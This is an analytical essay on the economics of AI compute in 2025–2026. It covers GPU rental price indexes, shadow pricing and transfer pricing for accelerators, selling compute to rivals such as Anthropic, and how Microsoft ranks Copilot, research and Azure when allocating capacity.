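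Token use seems to be growing much faster than compute, but this doesn't prove that demand for chips is too. Microsoft said in July that it had quadrupled the throughput of its Copilot workloads since the start of the year. With a similar gain, OpenAI could have served 2.5 times as many tokens using fewer chips. But token counts can also understate the demand for compute, because they treat all tokens as equal even though larger models use more compute per token.

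Microsoft's growth is consistent with it selling all the capacity it can install. It expects to roughly double its total capacity in two years, or about 41% a year, and Azure's revenue grew by 43% in the quarter to June. The match is only suggestive, because Azure also sells a lot of computing unrelated to AI.

### What rental prices show

SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* includes a price history for the H100. The ranges cover the middle half of the prices it collected.

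| H100, per hour | Early 2025 | October 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| On demand | $2.70–3.00 | $2.20–3.00 | sold out |
| One-year contract | $1.80–2.10 | $1.45–1.95 | $2.00–2.70 |
| SemiAnalysis's combined index | $3.60 | $2.84 | $2.80 |

The midpoint of the price range for one-year contracts rose 38% between October and March. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* attributes the surge in demand to Anthropic's coding agent, new open-weight models and labs that had just raised money. The combined index, which gives more weight to the largest clouds, hardly moved over the same months, but on-demand H100s were sold out from February. This was a shortage in the strict sense, because customers willing to pay the usual price couldn't get them.

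Newer chips became more expensive to rent later in the year. In *Бульбашка ШІ тримається упевнено*, Sizov (2026) reports that the hourly price of Nvidia's B200 rose from $6.38 to $8.92 on Ornn's index in the three months to early December, and from $5.52 to $6.62 on SemiAnalysis's. Both indexes rose, but Ornn's ended about a third higher. Asking prices can also exceed what renters pay. In mid-October, the median advertised price of an H100 was $3.53 an hour, 29% more than the transaction index of $2.74, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026).

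Older chips are a better test because they should lose value as faster ones arrive. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* gives median advertised prices by chip age.

| Chips released in | October 2024 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 or later | $2.12 | $5.45 |
| 2020 to 2023 | $1.35 | $1.60 |
| Before 2020 | $1.77 | $1.06 |

Some of the rise in the first row probably comes from expensive new chips joining the list, rather than from price increases for existing ones. The second row is more telling because the group it covers, which includes the H100 and the 2020 A100, costs more than it did two years earlier. In theCUBE's *Carmen Li, Silicon Data & Compute Exchange*, the founder of Silicon Data, another index company, said in 2026 that on-demand rents for both chips had risen 15% to 20% since January. Ornn's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* credits open-weight models with keeping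 older chips useful. But scarcity hasn't stopped chips from before 2020 from losing value.

Rental prices can show whether a compute shortage affects the whole market or just one company, which executives' statements can't do. Microsoft told investors it was short of capacity in both 2025 and 2026. H100 rents fell for most of 2025, so other companies evidently had H100s to spare while Microsoft was looking for finished buildings. In 2026, rents rose across several chip generations at once, which suggests a wider shortage. Rents are also harder to inflate than orders, because renters pay for every hour.

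Some buyers expect the shortage to last. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported in April that companies were paying more than the current rate to secure chips for later, although long contracts normally come with a discount.

Rents are still an imperfect guide to demand. Most compute is sold under long contracts that an index of hourly rents may miss, and a lab spending investors' money pushes up rents just as much as a profitable one.

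Token prices fell during 2026 while chip rents rose (Phillips, 2026, *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*). Both can happen at once because the cost of a token is a chip's hourly rent divided by the number of tokens it produces in an hour. If rents rise by 40% and each chip produces four times as many tokens, the cost per token falls by 65%.

### The sceptics' case

Sceptics argue that much of this demand would disappear if users paid the full cost. Labs have raised far more money than they have earned, and they use some of it to subsidise access. By the elasticity formula, if subsidies ended and prices doubled, use would halve at *e* = 1 and fall by 43% at *e* = 0.8. Either drop would probably end the shortage for a while. However, nobody outside the labs knows how large the subsidies are, which weakens the argument. OpenAI's summer discounts suggest that a single lab's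 subsidy mostly takes customers from rivals, but they don't show what would happen if every lab raised its prices together.

Flat-rate plans could inflate demand, because someone who pays a fixed monthly fee has no reason beyond the provider's usage limits to stop an agent doing work of little value. Microsoft tested this in June 2026, when it began charging for GitHub Copilot, its coding assistant, according to use. In July it reported that consumption had been stronger than it expected and that business customers were still adding seats. Customers would have cut back or left if most of their use had been waste. Copilot's revenue also grew more than 60% from the previous quarter, but this is weaker evidence, because charging for use that was previously free raises revenue even if usage doesn't grow.

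*Microsoft Q1 Earnings* (Millward, 2026) reports that use of paid credits for GitHub's agents had more than doubled by October. The number of customers paying by use for other Copilot products had grown by more than 75% in the quarter. Microsoft gave no starting totals for either. Satya Nadella said he didn't want customers "token-maxxing", or using tokens for the sake of it, which suggests that some do. Hood expected usage-based pricing to spread more slowly in office work than it had among programmers.

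Paid demand for coding agents looks real, but there is less evidence of it for office agents. Later figures will be harder to interpret because, from 1 December, Microsoft turned on usage-based billing by default for small businesses with Copilot. A rise in paying customers may partly reflect customers who never changed the setting.

The third objection is that demand depends on two or three labs. Microsoft replies that nearly 90% of its $214 billion in cloud revenue for the year to June came from customers other than frontier model companies. But that total includes Office subscriptions and other software. The labs provided the rest, at least $21 billion. If nearly all of that was spent on Azure, which had revenue of just over $100 billion, the labs would account for about a fifth of Azure's revenue and a larger share of its AI compute.

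Microsoft's backlog depends more heavily on the frontier labs. It grew by 84% over the year to $678 billion, but by only 25% without OpenAI. Those figures imply that OpenAI accounts for at least $217 billion of the backlog, or nearly a third. But customers outside the frontier labs accounted for all of the increase from the previous quarter. The sceptics are right about the large contracts signed in 2025, but less so about what Microsoft has sold since.

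OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were together probably using less than a quarter of the world's running AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI added about 1.3 million H100-equivalents that year, roughly an eighth of the world's increase. A few labs therefore can't account for most of the demand, but they could still determine whether compute is scarce. If buyers want 10% more compute than exists, one large lab could close the gap by cutting back sharply. Such a cut would hurt clouds that rent mainly to a few labs much more than it would hurt Microsoft. Nadella made the same point in October when he said a cloud with "like four customers" is not a business, though he was also promoting his own company.

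By late November a few buyers had more compute than they needed. Brokers described AI start-ups quietly trying to rent out servers, according to The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need*. *SpaceX, the First Canary in the AI Chip Rental Mine* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Anthropic had handed back chips and that SpaceX had cut its rent for Nvidia's Blackwell chips from $15.50 an hour to about $11. That was still above Ornn's $8.92 for a B200, a Blackwell chip, so SpaceX may simply have been asking too much.

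New American limits on Chinese customers' remote access to Nvidia chips freed more capacity. Sizov reports that the head of one neocloud put it at perhaps 1 gigawatt, about as much as Microsoft adds in a quarter. Ornn saw a single small drop in on-demand prices. CFi.CN's *AI核心指标尚未亮红灯 GPU租赁需求韧性超预期* (2026) says some firms have detected slower growth in token use, which would be a more serious warning because it could persist after the market had absorbed the returned chips. Rents had not fallen in response by early December.

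## The economics of renting out an accelerator or using it yourself

In early December 2026, a B200 cost $8.92 an hour to rent on Ornn's index. Electricity for the similar B300 costs its owner about 15 cents an hour, on Epoch AI's figures. A cloud company that gives such a chip to its own researchers therefore loses nearly 60 times as much in rent as it spends on electricity. If renting the chip out is the best alternative, that lost rent is the opportunity cost of using it.

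In the April 2026 article *Mythos, Muse, and the Opportunity Cost of Compute*, Ben Thompson of the business newsletter Stratechery imagines a factory with a marginal cost of $10, meaning that each extra widget costs $10 to make. The factory will keep producing at any price above $10, even if it never earns back the cost of the building, because each sale still brings in more than the widget cost to make. Thompson thinks AI chips have almost no marginal cost. They are so expensive compared with their electricity that every owner will keep them running, and the decision that matters is what to run on them.

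He was replying to the analyst Doug O'Laughlin, who wrote in January 2025 that reasoning models had brought marginal costs back to an industry used to serving extra users almost for free. Microsoft's Satya Nadella took a similar view in June, saying "There is real marginal cost to software" in Stratechery's *An Interview with Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella About Finding Core Competencies*. The disagreement is mostly about which time period to consider. This year's fleet is fixed, so running a thousand more agents displaces other work. Over several years, the owner can buy more chips to run those agents, and those chips are a marginal cost like any other. A software company that buys its tokens from someone else pays that cost immediately.

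Any chip that someone else would rent has an opportunity cost, whether or not its owner runs a cloud. Thompson therefore goes too far when he says that Meta can serve consumers with no opportunity cost because it has no cloud business. Within two months of Thompson's claim, Mark Zuckerberg had said that Meta would be willing to resell spare capacity, as the technology analyst Evans (2026) reported.

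### Dividing 100,000 accelerators

Take an invented company with 100,000 accelerators. It can rent them out, run its own products on them or give them to its researchers. Each use has better and worse opportunities, and sensible managers take the best ones first, so every additional accelerator is worth less than the one before. If *q* is the number of accelerators in a use, in thousands, the yearly value of one more, in thousands of dollars, is

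rental: 30 − 0.25q

own products: 40 − 0.5q

research: 50 − 1.5q

The company should divide its accelerators between research and rental so that the last one in each use is worth the same. If the last one in research were worth $26,000 and the last one in rental $18,000, moving one from rental to research would gain $8,000. The company should keep moving them until the two values are equal.

Call the common value λ. Setting each expression equal to λ and solving for *q* gives 120 − 4λ for rental, 80 − 2λ for products and 33.3 − 0.67λ for research. Together they have to come to 100, so

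233.3 − 6.67λ = 100, and λ = 20

| Use | Accelerators | Total value per year | Average value | Value of the last one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rental | 40,000 | $1.0 billion | $25,000 | $20,000 |
| Own products | 40,000 | $1.2 billion | $30,000 | $20,000 |
| Research | 20,000 | $0.7 billion | $35,000 | $20,000 |

The shadow price is $20,000, because one more accelerator would add that much wherever the company put it. Moving 10,000 accelerators from rental to research would add $125 million of research value but lose $212.5 million of rental income, even though research has the higher average value per accelerator.

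Companies can be short of compute for their own use and still be right to rent some out. If an accelerator costs $12,000 a year, the company in this example would like to keep buying until the last one was worth only $12,000 a year, which would leave it with about 153,000. It has 53,000 fewer than that, but it still does best by renting out 40,000 of the accelerators it has.

Suppose instead that the company has already promised 60,000 accelerators to renters under long contracts. It uses 25,000 of the rest for products and 15,000 for research. The last accelerator in each of those two uses is worth $27,500 a year, but the last rented one is worth only $15,000. The company would gain $12,500 a year by moving one accelerator from renters to its own use, but the contracts forbid it.

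In total, the mistake costs $125 million a year, or about 4% of the $2.9 billion that the best split would produce. The loss is fairly small because misallocating the first few accelerators costs almost nothing. People inside the company would probably think it was much larger, since they would see valuable projects waiting while renters used chips for less valuable work. But their complaints would be poor evidence of a mistake, because researchers who pay nothing for compute would ask for about 33,000 accelerators and so would complain even under the best split.

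### What the simple rule leaves out

The example counts only one year's value, but a customer may stay for many years. Suppose an accelerator earns $15,000 this year running the company's own software but would earn $20,000 from a renter. If the software also wins subscribers who yield $3,000 a year in profit for four more years, those profits are worth about $10,000 today at an 8% discount rate, which makes the software the better use. In January, Microsoft (2026) gave investors this kind of reason for not putting all its new GPUs into Azure. But cloud customers can also bring in profits for years, and a manager who wants more chips has an incentive to overestimate how long subscribers will stay.

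Profit margins are a poor substitute for this calculation because, in a shortage, profit per accelerator matters more. Microsoft's productivity software had an operating margin of 60% that quarter, and its cloud segment had 42%. If one accelerator could bring in either $25,000 of software revenue or $40,000 of cloud revenue, the cloud would earn more profit from it at those margins, $16,800 compared with $15,000 for software.

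Research is the hardest use to value. Suppose an experiment needs 10,000 accelerators for a year and would be worth $3 billion if it worked. With a 10% chance of success, each accelerator is worth $30,000, well above the shadow price. With a 5% chance, it is worth $15,000, and the company should rent the accelerators out. Nobody can reliably tell a 5% chance from a 10% chance in advance, whereas the rent is set by contract, so companies that demand firm numbers will tend to give research too little compute. Researchers also adapt to this. Andrew Dai, who left Google to found a start-up, said colleagues who wanted more compute often chose short-term questions that might improve the next Gemini, Google's main model, according to The Star's *Google's own AI researchers jockey for access to its computing* (2026).

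The assumption that value falls smoothly also fails for large training runs. A run that needs 20,000 accelerators in one place may be worth almost nothing with 10,000. The company then has to compare a whole plan that includes the run with one that doesn't, because the effect of moving a single accelerator doesn't show whether the run is worthwhile.

Long contracts protect an owner against falling rents but prevent it from taking the accelerator back for its own use. Suppose a renter offers $20,000 a year for five years, and next year the accelerator is equally likely to be worth $30,000 or $10,000 to the owner's own lab. An owner that rents for one year at a time can use the accelerator itself in the first case and rent it out again in the second. If rents stay at $20,000, the accelerator will be worth $25,000 to the owner next year on average. But a bad year for the lab may well be a bad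 year for AI generally. If rents fell to $12,000 in that case, the average would be $21,000, only $1,000 more than the contract pays.

The website Mentat reports that Elon Musk asked for a short lease when SpaceX rented compute to Anthropic, in case SpaceX needed the compute back. A short lease also lets the renter leave, and Anthropic had returned chips by late November.

Accelerators also differ in how many outsiders want them. An executive at Nebius told The Information that the few customers who ask about TPUs are often people who used them at Google. CoreWeave's Nick Robbins put demand for Nvidia GPUs at 99% of the market. He is selling GPUs, so the figure is best not taken literally, but a chip that few outsiders can use does have a low opportunity cost, so its owner should keep it for internal work and rent out more popular chips. TPUs fit this only partly, because the few outside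 companies that use them heavily, Anthropic and Meta, want enormous numbers of them.

Finally, an owner that turns customers away may lose them later. In Stratechery's *Microsoft and Software Survival*, Thompson compares Azure with chipmakers such as Intel and Texas Instruments before TSMC. Outside chip designers could rent space on these companies' production lines, but risked losing it whenever the owner needed the line for its own chips. TSMC won those designers by making chips only for other companies. Thompson thinks a cloud provider that sells only to outsiders could now make a similar offer.

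An owner that takes capacity back from one customer may lose others too, because they all learn that their own supply is less secure. The size of that loss won't be clear until the shortage ends, because few customers can find capacity elsewhere now. Nadella said in June that he did not want to disappoint Azure's business customers and had turned away "easy money" from new AI labs that wanted raw GPUs.

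### Internal prices and why managers fight over them

Headquarters could calculate the shadow price and order each division to use the right number of accelerators, but it seldom knows enough to do so. Division managers know far more about what their projects are worth. One solution is a transfer price, the price one part of a company charges another. If the invented company charged its own teams $20,000 for each accelerator, the product managers would take 40,000 and the researchers 20,000 without being told to.

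In 1956, the economist Jack Hirshleifer worked out the general rule for what one division of a company should charge another. Baldenius (2009), in *Internal Pricing*, explains that the company does best when this transfer price equals marginal cost, including opportunity cost when outsiders would buy the same thing. He adds that the rule is hard to use because headquarters usually can't work out that cost.

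The market rent can be too high to use as the internal price. Suppose the rental value in the example falls because the company has to lower everyone's rent to attract another customer. With 40,000 accelerators rented, each customer pays $25,000, but one more rental would add only $20,000 to the company's income. The table compares the right price with two simpler ones. In the last row, teams inside the company pay the same rent as outside customers, set so that all 100,000 accelerators are in use.

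| Internal price | Products | Research | Left for renters | Value lost per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $12,000 (what an accelerator costs) | 56,000 | 25,300 | 18,700 | $142 million |
| $20,000 (opportunity cost) | 40,000 | 20,000 | 40,000 | none |
| $23,750 (market rent) | 32,500 | 17,500 | 50,000 | $31 million |

Charging internal teams only what the accelerator cost is most harmful here, because they then use chips on work worth less than the rent the company could have earned. Baldenius finds that a discount from the market price works especially well when the supplying division is short of capacity, as the cloud division is in this example.

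Managers dispute transfer prices because their pay usually depends on their own division's profit. With 60,000 accelerators in internal use, adding $1,000 to the annual price of each one moves $60 million from the product and research budgets to the cloud division, but the company earns nothing extra. Stanford GSB's *Use Weighted Averages to Determine Transfer Pricing* gives the example of German managers at a carmaker, who might feel cheated if the company set a low internal price on their engines to save tax.

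Each way of settling the dispute has a weakness. If the price depends on cost, the supplying division tends to inflate the cost it helps report. If the managers negotiate, haggling takes time, and a team that has already rewritten its software for one kind of chip is in a weak position. Teams that expect this will be slower to rewrite their software, even when the company would profit from it. *Capacity Rights Full Cost Transfer Pricing* argues that companies have to decide internal prices and control of the capacity together. For example, a research lab whose budget paid for 20,000 accelerators may think it owns them, regardless of what the cloud division could now charge to rent them out.

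Around 2009, Google tried an internal market for ordinary processors, memory and disks (Stokely, Winget and colleagues, 2025, *Using a Market Economy to Provision Compute Resources Across Planet-wide Clusters*). It gave engineering teams budgets in an internal currency and ran six auctions over several months. Software raised the price of any oversubscribed resource until demand no longer exceeded supply. Starting prices were higher in crowded data centres, to encourage teams to move.

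Some teams sold their places in crowded data centres and moved to emptier ones. Others paid a large premium to stay, presumably because moving would have meant reworking their software. Headquarters would have struggled to tell these two groups apart by asking them. But teams also learned to profit from price differences between auctions, and Google began designing a budgeting process to discourage hoarding. Google's own staff reported these early results without a comparison group, so the results are better evidence that such a market can work than of how much it saves.

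AI researchers at Google Brain, one of the two labs that Google merged in 2023, had a similar system. The Star reports that they bought chips with credits, at a price that changed with demand, and that some used the credits of colleagues who were asleep or on holiday.

In *Why Markets Could (But Don't Currently) Solve Resource Allocation Problems in Systems*, Shneidman, Ng and colleagues explain why markets for allocating computing resources rarely last. People can't easily say how much compute a job will need, let alone what it is worth to them. Invented currencies also cause trouble, because heavy users run out, others hoard, and credits for newcomers push up prices.

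A research lab also has no sales revenue to pay for compute, so headquarters has to give it a budget. At $20,000 per accelerator, a $400 million budget amounts to an allocation of 20,000 accelerators. Internal prices are therefore most useful for dividing compute among similar teams. They help much less in deciding how much compute research should get compared with paying customers, because someone senior still has to choose the research budget.

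### Selling to a rival

Google both supplies its rival Anthropic with TPUs and owns part of the company. Selling to a rival brings in rent and raises the value of any stake, but it may also strengthen a company that takes the seller's customers. Ignoring legal limits on refusing to supply, selling pays if

R + (1 − p)(sG − L) > 0

*R* is the extra profit from renting to the rival instead of putting the compute to its next-best use. *G* is how much the compute adds to the rival's value, *s* is the share of the rival that the owner holds, and *L* is what the owner's own AI business loses when the rival gets the compute. *p* is the proportion of the compute that the rival could replace from other suppliers. To the extent that the rival can replace it, refusing to rent doesn't weaken the rival, so it neither prevents this loss nor changes the value of the owner's stake.

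Suppose *R* is $1 billion, *G* is $5 billion, *L* is $4 billion and the owner holds 10% of the rival.

| Share the rival could replace | Owner's gain from selling |
|---|---|
| none | −$2.5 billion |
| 50% | −$0.75 billion |
| 80% | +$0.3 billion |
| all | +$1 billion |

Selling becomes the better choice once the rival could replace about 71% of the compute. The owner's stake in the rival makes little difference. If the rival had no other supplier, the owner would need a 60% stake in it, rather than 10%, to break even. A stake can also add risk, because the rent and the shares would both lose value if the rival failed.

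A shortage makes withholding chips from a rival more attractive. Other customers are waiting for the same chips, so *R* is only the extra amount the rival would pay above their price, and the rival will find it harder to get chips elsewhere. But a rich rival can outbid smaller buyers, so a refusal usually makes it pay more or wait longer, and a smaller company goes without.

Withholding compute makes the most sense when the rival needs a very large block of chips by a certain date and nobody else can deliver it, or when the rival's software runs well only on the owner's chips. The case is also stronger if the rival would take customers mainly from the owner. Google, for example, would suffer little harm if a stronger Anthropic took business mostly from OpenAI. The owner also needs a good use of its own for the chips. Evans says xAI, which is now part of SpaceX, rented compute to Anthropic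 because xAI had "screwed up its models". If so, the chips were worth little to xAI itself, and renting them out made sense, even to a competitor.

If several clouds offer suitable chips, a cloud that refuses to rent to a rival mostly sends it to another cloud, which then collects the rent. Anthropic has made deals with Google, Microsoft and SpaceX, so none of them alone could have stopped it for long. Google could probably have slowed it the most, because of the number of TPUs involved.

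The research firm SemiAnalysis is the best-known critic of Google's decision to sell compute. Its analysts Kan, Brookhart and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Gemini is Cooked but GCP is Cooking* that Google is selling more than 20% of the TPUs it ships between July 2026 and the end of 2027 directly to Anthropic, not counting those it rents out. They object more to the long contracts than to the sales, because they say Meta and SpaceX kept the option of taking compute back for their own researchers.

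One of the co-authors, Dylan Patel, had argued in March that Anthropic secured its capacity before Google understood how much Gemini would need, according to Lightsource's *Google Sold Anthropic a Million TPUs*. The invented company that promised 60,000 accelerators too early made a similar mistake. Lightsource attributes the sale to Google judging its cloud division on revenue and growth. Unless Google counts the harm to Gemini among the division's costs, a sale to Anthropic will look better to the division than it is for Google as a whole.

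Kan and colleagues compare roughly $200 billion of outside AI sales at Google by the end of 2027 with $12 billion a year from Gemini. The comparison is uneven because the first figure is a forecast for late 2027, the second is an estimate for mid-2026, and neither includes what Gemini does for Google's other products. Total sales also don't measure what the last 100,000 TPUs would have been worth to DeepMind.

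They also put DeepMind's chances of returning to the frontier at zero, but Gemini 4 proved them wrong within months. Gemini's earlier delays had causes besides compute. In Axios' *Google's slump in AI race driven in part by low morale* (2026), current and former employees blamed poor morale. Fortune's *How stalled models, missed deadlines and staff burnout lead to the unraveling* (2026) describes departures and a dispute over defence contracts. Google may well have sold too much too early, but the evidence doesn't show that selling to Anthropic was itself a mistake.

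Google Cloud's Thomas Kurian has said that Google supplies Anthropic because Google is a "platform company". He has an interest in the sale, but his argument is somewhat persuasive. Many cloud customers could one day compete with Google, and they would notice if it refused chips to a company for competing with it.

### Does owning demand beat owning supply?

Thompson made a broader prediction in his April article, that "owning demand will ultimately trump owning supply." He reasoned that the lab with the best product attracts the most users, and their money lets it buy compute even at a high price. His example is Anthropic's TPU deal, which in effect took supply from Google because TSMC couldn't simply make more chips. OpenAI was telling its investors almost the opposite at the time, that its early push for compute gave it a key advantage over Anthropic.

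Events since April mostly support Thompson's view of who gets the chips. Anthropic's rapidly growing revenue helped it rent from companies that also build their own models. In November, by Stratechery's reading of its results, Amazon signalled that it would accept lower margins to serve frontier customers. Google's agreement in June to buy compute from SpaceX, which Stratechery also covered, is weaker evidence because Google already has plenty of both supply and demand. It still shows that even a very large owner may have to buy compute from others.

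But in the short run, spending more can only change who gets the existing chips. A lab that becomes popular after AWS has sold most of its 2027 capacity may have to wait, and may lose users in the meantime. Thompson noted complaints in April that Anthropic, short of compute, had allegedly made its Claude models worse. He also conceded that supply might matter most if more compute makes a better product. This is a serious objection, because research and training both need a great deal of compute.

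A lab that wins the chips may still make little profit on them. Suppose a lab earns $30,000 a year from each accelerator before paying rent. If its rivals can earn nearly as much, they may bid the rent up to $28,000, and the chip's owner will collect most of the money. The lab keeps a large profit only if customers prefer its product enough to pay more for it. OpenAI's gains from its summer discounts came mostly from other labs, which suggests that many customers switch readily, at least on OpenRouter.

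The economist Brad DeLong doubts that labs will keep much profit. In *Is Anthropic Making Money?*, he expects AI models to become a commodity that is expensive to run, with competition keeping prices low. He compares the business to airlines, which are enormously useful but earn very little. Thompson moved some way towards this view in October, after Anthropic published its accounts ahead of its share sale. He judged the company's core business very profitable but warned that competition might eliminate all the profits.

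His April claim therefore works better as a forecast of which labs will get compute than of who will profit from it. The owners' advantage may not last, because they can charge scarcity rents only while chips are scarce. A lab whose customers stay for other reasons, such as software they have built around its models, could keep earning from them after rents fall.

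## How Microsoft and Google divide their capacity

On an earnings call in January 2026, Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, explained how the company allocates its new GPUs. Morgan Stanley analyst Keith Weiss had said investors were worried that spending was growing faster than they expected and Azure a little slower. Hood said that GPUs go first to Microsoft's Copilot products, its AI assistants for office work and programming, and then to research and product development. Azure gets "the remainder", according to Microsoft's transcript. She suggested reading the company's Azure forecast as an "allocated capacity guide", meaning that it shows how much compute Microsoft has decided to give Azure and that customers would buy more if they could.

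Satya Nadella told investors the reason was that winning Copilot customers matters as well as winning Azure customers, and Microsoft wants the mix of businesses with the highest lifetime value, meaning what a customer is worth over all the years it stays. "We don't want to maximize just one business of ours," he said. The share price was falling in after-hours trading at the time, so he and Hood had an obvious motive to present Azure's growth rate as a choice. But they were also telling paying cloud customers that they come last, which few companies would say lightly.

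Microsoft can't follow this order strictly. Copilot needs only enough capacity to serve its users, but researchers can always use more GPUs, so putting research ahead of Azure without a limit would leave Azure with nothing. Microsoft must therefore limit how much capacity research gets, and that limit, which it doesn't publish, largely determines how much is left for Azure.

### What the order cost Azure

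Azure grew 39% in the December 2025 quarter. Hood said that growth would have been "over 40" if Azure had received all the GPUs that came online that quarter and the one before. At the time, outsiders couldn't convert these percentages into dollars because Microsoft didn't publish Azure's quarterly revenue. It first did so in October 2026, reporting $33.17 billion for the September quarter (Wheatley, 2026, *Microsoft's stock rises on solid earnings and revenue beat*).

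That was 48% more than a year earlier, so Azure's revenue in the September 2025 quarter was

33.17 / 1.48 ≈ $22.4 billion

If revenue grew steadily from there, it was about $24.7 billion in the December 2025 quarter. Dividing by 1.39 gives about $17.8 billion for the December 2024 quarter. One point of growth is 1% of that, or roughly $180 million. Directions on Microsoft (2025) reported that Azure and related services brought in more than $75 billion in the year to June 2025, or about $19 billion a quarter, which would make one point roughly $190 million.

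Microsoft therefore gave up at least $180 million of Azure revenue in the quarter. The true figure is probably higher, since "over 40" could mean 40.5 or 44. If Hood was comparing that with Azure's 38% growth excluding currency movements, the gap was at least two points. Her example also leaves out the GPUs that Copilot and the researchers already had. A GPU that started work in mid-December would have earned almost nothing that quarter but a full quarter's rent in the next.

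The table shows how much hardware would be needed to earn the missing revenue if the hardware ran for the whole quarter and customers paid only enough to cover its cost. Epoch AI puts that cost at 24 cents a year for each dollar of purchase price.

| If Azure had grown by | Extra revenue in the quarter | Hardware needed to earn it |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | $180 million | $3 billion |
| 42% | $530 million | $9 billion |
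| 45% | $1.1 billion | $18 billion |

Microsoft's capital expenditure was $37.5 billion that quarter, and about two-thirds of it, or $25 billion, went to short-lived equipment, mainly GPUs and CPUs. The first row is unlikely because it would mean that Copilot and research received very little of the new hardware, when Hood said Microsoft was increasing what it gave its research teams. The third row is also unlikely, because Hood would surely have picked a round number bigger than 40. The cost for the quarter seems most likely to have been several hundred million dollars, or around 2% of Azure's revenue.

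### Customers who don't have to queue

Hood's order applies only to GPUs that Microsoft hasn't already sold. On the same call, Mark Moerdler, an analyst at Bernstein, pointed out that Microsoft spreads the cost of servers over six years, while its contracts last two and a half years on average. He asked how Microsoft could be sure of earning the money back. Hood replied that the average includes many short contracts for office software. She said most of the GPUs Microsoft was buying already had customers for most of their useful life, and contracts with some of the largest customers covered all of it.

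Herrera reports that Anthropic, for example, has promised to spend at least $44.9 billion on Microsoft compute between November 2026 and May 2033, whether or not it uses the capacity. That is about $6.8 billion a year for six and a half years, slightly longer than Microsoft expects a server to last.

Microsoft can't take these chips back when Copilot needs them. In practice, the largest labs therefore have priority over Copilot, at least for the GPUs that Microsoft bought to serve those labs. Only customers without such contracts get what is left over.

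OpenAI is by far Microsoft's largest customer among the labs, and accounted for about 45% of its contracted backlog in January. In the September 2026 quarter, OpenAI provided $10 billion of Microsoft's revenue, about 11% of the total (Bishop, 2026, *Bigger than Bing or Xbox*). If all of that were Azure revenue, OpenAI would account for 30% of Azure. Microsoft's annual figures had suggested that all the frontier labs together made up about a fifth of Azure revenue. Either OpenAI's spending jumped over the summer or some of the $10 billion is for something other than compute.

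Corden (2026), in *"Around 70%" of Microsoft's AI business still depends ENTIRELY on OpenAI*, reports an analysis of Microsoft's filings that put OpenAI's share of the company's AI revenue at around 70%. In April, Microsoft (2026) told investors that its AI business was bringing in more than $37 billion a year, and 70% of that would be about $6.5 billion a quarter. That is roughly consistent with the $10 billion if OpenAI's spending grew by about half in six months, which is fast but plausible.

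### How Azure sped up from last place

| Quarter ending | Azure growth | Microsoft's comments on capacity |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 39% | efficiency gains let it move some capacity to Azure |
| March 2026 | 40% | it delivered capacity earlier in the quarter |
| June 2026 | 43% | efficiency gains and earlier deliveries |
| September 2026 | 48% | some outside suppliers delivered late |

Microsoft didn't announce any change to Hood's order during these months. In April, Karl Keirstead of UBS asked whether it had a general framework for dividing new capacity between its own products and Azure. Hood gave no percentages, but said she expected the pressure between the two to persist and that Microsoft would remain short of capacity at least through 2026.

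Azure's growth could still speed up even though Azure got capacity last, because the amount left over was increasing. Microsoft was adding about a gigawatt of capacity every quarter. It also needed less compute for each Copilot request, so the products that got capacity first left more for Azure.

A rough calculation shows how large the second effect could be. Between the January and July calls, paid seats for Microsoft 365 Copilot, the office assistant, doubled from 15 million to 30 million. Conversations per user nearly doubled over a full year, so they may have grown about 1.4-fold in those six months. Together, these increases would multiply use by 2.8. But Microsoft had quadrupled the throughput of its Copilot workloads since the start of the year. If each conversation needed the same amount of work, Copilot would have used about 30% less compute in July than in January.

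Actual savings were probably smaller, because Copilot was also taking on longer tasks. In June Microsoft released Cowork, an agent for tasks with many steps. Still, Copilot's need for compute almost certainly grew much more slowly than its use.

Microsoft has also replaced some large models in its products with smaller ones of its own. On the July call, Microsoft said that one of these cut GPU costs by 89% in its Dynamics 365 business software and another by up to 84% in PowerPoint. Those are presumably its best examples. Nadella said that in one security system, a small model handles 90% of the tasks and a frontier model does the rest.

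In the year to June, Microsoft also nearly halved the time between a GPU's arrival and first use in the company's largest regions. Azure can sell the capacity freed in these ways within the same quarter.

Microsoft also rents capacity from other companies. In 2025 it signed large contracts with neoclouds such as Nebius, which lets it serve more customers before its own data centers are ready. But this makes it dependent on its suppliers' schedules, and some suppliers were late in the September quarter. Azure's revenue still grew 48%, above the roughly 45% Microsoft had forecast. Higher prices may have contributed to that growth, so Azure's customers didn't necessarily get 48% more compute.

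Capital expenditure has become a less reliable guide to this rented capacity. In July Microsoft started assuming that its data centres last 25 years instead of 15, so fewer of its leases count as capital spending. This change reduced its 2026 capital spending forecast from about $190 billion to about $175 billion, although it still planned to build and rent the same amount.

### The customers Microsoft turned away

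In October 2025, before Hood described the order, Nadella defended Microsoft's decisions to turn down some business. He told investors that the company had to fund its own research because that would set it apart in the long run. He added that he felt better the day after each refusal, Millward reports.

In July 2026, Microsoft executives told Business Insider that the company served Copilot before Azure customers while raising its cloud sales quotas by 30%, according to *Nadella sets a condition for the AI boom on CNN* (Stanciuc, 2026). This suggests that Microsoft was following the order of priority that Hood described to investors, since the executives described the same one six months later. The higher quotas also meant that salespeople had to sell much more of a service that Microsoft might not be able to deliver.

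The Business Index's *Microsoft's Lost Clients Expose A Global AI Compute Shortage* (2026) reports that Microsoft admitted turning away customers and losing ground to AWS, and that it plans to triple its data-centre capacity to more than 38 gigawatts by 2032. The newsletter is a weak source for such an admission. But Nadella had already said in June that he was refusing new AI labs that wanted raw GPUs, so the claim that Microsoft turned customers away is believable. Losses to AWS are harder to judge because AWS was short of capacity too.

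Microsoft's reported plan to triple its capacity to 38 gigawatts would continue the rate at which it was already building. The plan would add about 25 gigawatts to a little under 13 over roughly six years, or about four gigawatts a year.

By October Nadella was attributing the refusals partly to price. He said Microsoft would still take very large deals "as long as the pricing is right" and would otherwise wait for a broader range of customers, according to Millward. Microsoft's *FY27 Q1* shows a contracted backlog of $677 billion at the end of September, almost the same as in June. A flat backlog would be consistent with holding out for better prices, but the September quarter is also usually slow for signing contracts.

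### Has putting Copilot first paid off?

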